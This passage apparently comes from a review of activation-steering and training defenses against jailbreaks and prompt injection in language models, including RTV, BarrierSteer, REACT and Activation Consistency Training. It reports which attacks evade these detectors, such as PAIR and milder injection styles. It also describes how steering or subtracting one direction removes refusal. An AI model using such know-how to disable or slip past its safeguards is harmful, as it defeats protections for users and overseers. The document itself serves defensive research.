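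RTV computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint. RTV then measures how far the fingerprint lies from those of 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the new fingerprint, μ is a group's average, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together within the group. With only one number, d would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and harmful ones average −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt at 0 is then 4 standard deviations from the harmless average and 3 from the harmful one. RTV takes the smaller distance, here 3, and flags the prompt if that distance exceeds a threshold. It therefore flags prompts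 that resemble neither group, and needs no examples of jailbreaks.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield and flagged 7 of 100 harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.99. The test favored RTV because Derya and Sunar designed it after studying the fingerprints that this attack produces. On nine other attacks, with 50 prompts each, RTV caught at least 96% of the prompts from six, but 88% from GCG, 72% from AutoDAN and only 58% from PAIR. PAIR's prompts read like ordinary requests, and their fingerprints are close to those of harmless prompts.

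Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its calibration and threshold. The best attack had a 7% ASR and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to conflicting attacker goals, arguing that weakening refusal makes the fingerprint look less harmless. Their measurements do not clearly support this explanation. Harmless prompts had positive similarities to their refusal direction and harmful ones had negative similarities, so moving a harmful prompt away from refusal should also bring it closer to the harmless group. The formula printed for the attack also seems to favor prompts that are easier to detect. If the experiment used that formula, a better attack might succeed more than 7% of the time. All the tests used one model, Llama-3-8B.

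### BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer learns a safe region of hidden states and corrects the model when its hidden state leaves that region. Tran and colleagues collected replies to attack prompts and labeled each reply safe or unsafe. They gave every token's hidden state at layer 20 the label of its whole reply, which produced about 2.75 million examples per model. They then trained four small networks, aiming for all four to score each safe state at zero or higher and for at least one to score each unsafe state below zero. A smooth formula combines the four scores into one, B, which is close to the lowest.

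If any score is negative, the system looks for the smallest change that satisfies a safety condition. With one combined score, the answer has a closed form, meaning that a formula gives it without a search:

h′ = h + c × g

c = max(0, −αB − g · s) / |g|²

Here g is the direction in which B rises fastest, s is the change in the hidden state since the previous token, and α is the steering strength. Suppose g has length 1, B is −2 and α is 0.1. If the last step lowered B by about 3, then g · s = −3 and c = 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. The 3 cancels the last step, and only the 0.2 depends on α. If the last step had raised B by 3, c would be 0, because the state would already be moving toward safety.

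Under simplifying assumptions, the correction is mathematically guaranteed to move the hidden state toward the learned region. But Tran and colleagues state that one correction may not bring the state into the region, and that a state inside it can still lead to harmful text.

The tests used nine fixed attacks and one adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model. The training data came from the same nine fixed attacks, but with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack was not used in training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent at two strengths.

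| Model | Fixed, no defense | Fixed, α = 0.01 | Fixed, α = 0.1 | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, α = 0.01 | Adaptive, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 61.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 18.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 62.0 | 24.8 | 12.7 |

The Gemma results are the clearest evidence that fixed tests are not enough. BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack on Gemma, but more than half of the adaptive attacks succeeded even at the higher strength. Their success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

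Tran and colleagues state that their main results use a strength of 0.01, but the Gemma, Ministral and Llama figures match their separate results for 0.1. Only the Qwen figures match 0.01. The discrepancy matters most for Gemma and Ministral, because a strength of 0.01 gave them little or no protection against the adaptive attack. On Qwen, a strength of 0.1 raised over-refusal on XSTest from 29.4% to 60.1%. Even at 0.01, Qwen's score on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although three other edits caused a similar drop.

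How the correction is made seems to matter as well as the detector. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used BarrierSteer's detector to trigger a fixed steering vector, and the fixed attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer. A comparison with a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector would also have been useful.

A defense that stops adaptive attackers from achieving one goal can also fail when they pursue another. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The defense kept adaptive attackers from hijacking the tools that gpt-oss-20b used, but attackers who tried to change the details of a legitimate tool call succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. The researchers had fitted the steering direction to attacks written in one style, and attacks in a milder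 style got past it.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the context for the answer, so it can strengthen or weaken the effect of an edit.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered it away from refusal, using a difference of means from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They then varied what happened to the reasoning:

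| Steering | Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

Steering was much less effective when the model's original reasoning, which led toward refusal, was left in place. When the steered model wrote new reasoning, almost all the refusals disappeared. When Yang and colleagues kept the new reasoning but switched the steering off, about half of those refusals did not return, so the new reasoning alone produced part of the effect.

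These experiments weakened refusal, so they guide defenders only indirectly. If the effect also works in reverse, an edit that begins after a jailbroken model's reasoning has led it to comply will have to overcome that reasoning. Editing before the reasoning starts, or soon after it starts, should be easier. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not test this defense.

They also found that a search for stock phrases detected only 36% of this model's refusals in a sample of 50 hand-labeled replies. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, detected 84%. Scores from phrase searches are therefore even less reliable for this model than for ordinary chat models.

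*REACT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an early edit on the same DeepSeek model. A gate reads the hidden state at the third token of the reasoning and, if the request looks harmful, adds a safety vector once. On 273 harmful requests, the share of outputs with both safe reasoning and a safe answer rose from 29.1% to 82.1%. Versions of CAST and AlphaSteer adapted to the same training data reached 65.1% and 31.9%. The model refused 5.4% of harmless requests with the gated edit, almost the same as with no defense, and 10.7% when the edit was applied without the gate. The harmful requests used no jailbreak techniques, so the results do not show how well REACT resists jailbreaks.

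The same vector at the same strength worked much better when applied at the second to sixth tokens than at the seventh to ninth. The edit worked almost entirely by changing the next word. The group got about 98% of the benefit by substituting the word that the edit would have produced and leaving the hidden state alone, and almost none when they edited the hidden state but kept the original word.

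If one word is enough, a defender may not need to edit activations. SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), uses a second model to score the reasoning for safety as it appears, and inserts a short corrective phrase when the score is too low. REACT's gate, by comparison, needs only one hidden state.

### Activation Consistency Training

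A developer can also train a reasoning model to treat a jailbreak like the plain request behind it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did this with about 100 pairs of prompts per model, each a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The two prompts usually share no wording, but both end with the same template tokens, typically about six. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) adjusts the model to reduce

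L = the sum of ‖h_trained(jailbreak) − h_original(plain request)‖²

over those shared tokens and all the layers. As L shrinks, the model enters its reasoning in nearly the same state as if it had read the plain request, which it is more likely to refuse. Training on harmless prompts as well limits the damage to ordinary answers.

Shah and colleagues tested ACT against fixed jailbreaks and against a second language model, which they trained by reinforcement learning to attack each defended model. This attacker received the target's replies and a score for each, but had no access to the target's internals. It made up to 40 attempts per request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, the knowledge test. All figures are percentages.

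| Model | Fixed ASR, before → after ACT | Adaptive ASR, before → after ACT | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 → 2.4 | 100 → 14 | 60.9 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 → 0.0 | 100 → 0 | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 → 11.2 | 88 → 33 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 → 1.0 | 97 → 0 | 75.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 → 4.5 | 94 → 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 |

ACT resisted attacks far better than the competing method, which trains the model to copy safe reasoning and answers word for word. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the adaptive attacker succeeded 30% of the time against the competing method and never against ACT. ACT lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points. The adaptive attacker's success rates may be too low, because it was not the strongest attacker possible. On GPT-OSS-20B, it did worse with 40 attempts than the fixed prompts did with one. Shah and colleagues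 did not test attackers who use the model's gradients. When they used ACT against prompt injection, adaptive attackers succeeded in at least 37% of cases on every model.

The protection does not seem to depend on the reasoning that follows. When the researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with text arguing for compliance, taken from the undefended model, every ACT model still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks.

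To test whether a single direction explains this protection, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' hidden states at the shared tokens. They then added this direction to the original model and subtracted it from the trained one. On Qwen3-8B, the larger strength nearly swapped the two models' refusal rates on jailbreaks, with the original refusing all of them and the trained model refusing 1.2%. But the original model also refused 20.7% of harmless prompts. At half that strength, the original model refused no harmless prompts but only 61.2% of the jailbreaks.

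Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal, with a false refusal rate of 56.1%. The other three models did not reverse cleanly. On Gemma-4-E4B, adding the direction made the original model refuse only 33.7% of jailbreaks, and subtracting it left the trained model's defense intact. Shah and colleagues suspect that better settings would give cleaner results on these three models. A single direction can reproduce most of ACT's effect on jailbreaks in the two Qwen models, but even there it has not replaced the training, because strong steering also blocks harmless requests.

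### Who holds the weights

A runtime edit protects a model only when the operator applies it, since anyone with the weights can leave the edit out or reverse it. For a company that keeps its weights private, this is a problem only if someone steals them. The developer of an open model cannot use a runtime edit to control what other people do with their copies.

Edits to the weights, such as LED, ACT and the built-in version of Tripwire's clamp, protect users who download the model and leave it unchanged, but someone who wants harmful answers can try to undo them. In Shah and colleagues' steering experiment, subtracting one direction removed nearly all of Qwen3-8B's added protection. Finding that direction required both the trained and the original model. If the original is public, an attacker can meet that requirement, but could also just use the original. Further training may also weaken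 the defense unintentionally, and Shah and colleagues do not know how well ACT would withstand it.

### One layer among several

Proponents of runtime edits mostly present them as an addition to safety training. Tran and colleagues describe BarrierSteer this way and point out that an operator can add a barrier for a new risk without retraining the model. All four models they tested had already received safety training. BarrierSteer resisted the adaptive attack best on Llama-2-7B, which was also the hardest model to jailbreak with fixed attacks before any edit. This fits the idea that edits work best on top of strong training, but four models are too few to establish it.

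There is little evidence on combining specific defenses. With Jailbreak Antidote in place, retraining Llama-3-8B to resist jailbreaks added almost no protection. Shah and colleagues leave open whether ACT and other kinds of training would reinforce or interfere with each other.

Combining filters and detectors adds protection only if they miss different attacks. In Derya and Sunar's tests, JBShield's detector caught 77% of PAIR prompts and RTV caught 58%. If their misses were independent, a system using both would miss 0.23 × 0.42, or about 10%. If RTV missed everything that JBShield missed, the system would still miss 23%, and it would have the false alarms of both detectors. PAIR's prompts resemble harmless ones inside the model, so both detectors probably miss some of the same prompts. Derya and Sunar suggest adding a check on the meaning of the text, which may fail on different prompts.

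*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* tested steering together with a detector that reads the first tokens of the reply, and reported that the combination beat either part alone. In November 2026 its author, Subhadip Mitra, added a note that, because of errors in the evaluation code, the experiments do not support this result or the paper's finding that AlphaSteer is weak against prefilling. The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that a gate at a single layer cannot catch an attack whose hidden states look harmless at that layer. This argument does not depend on those experiments.
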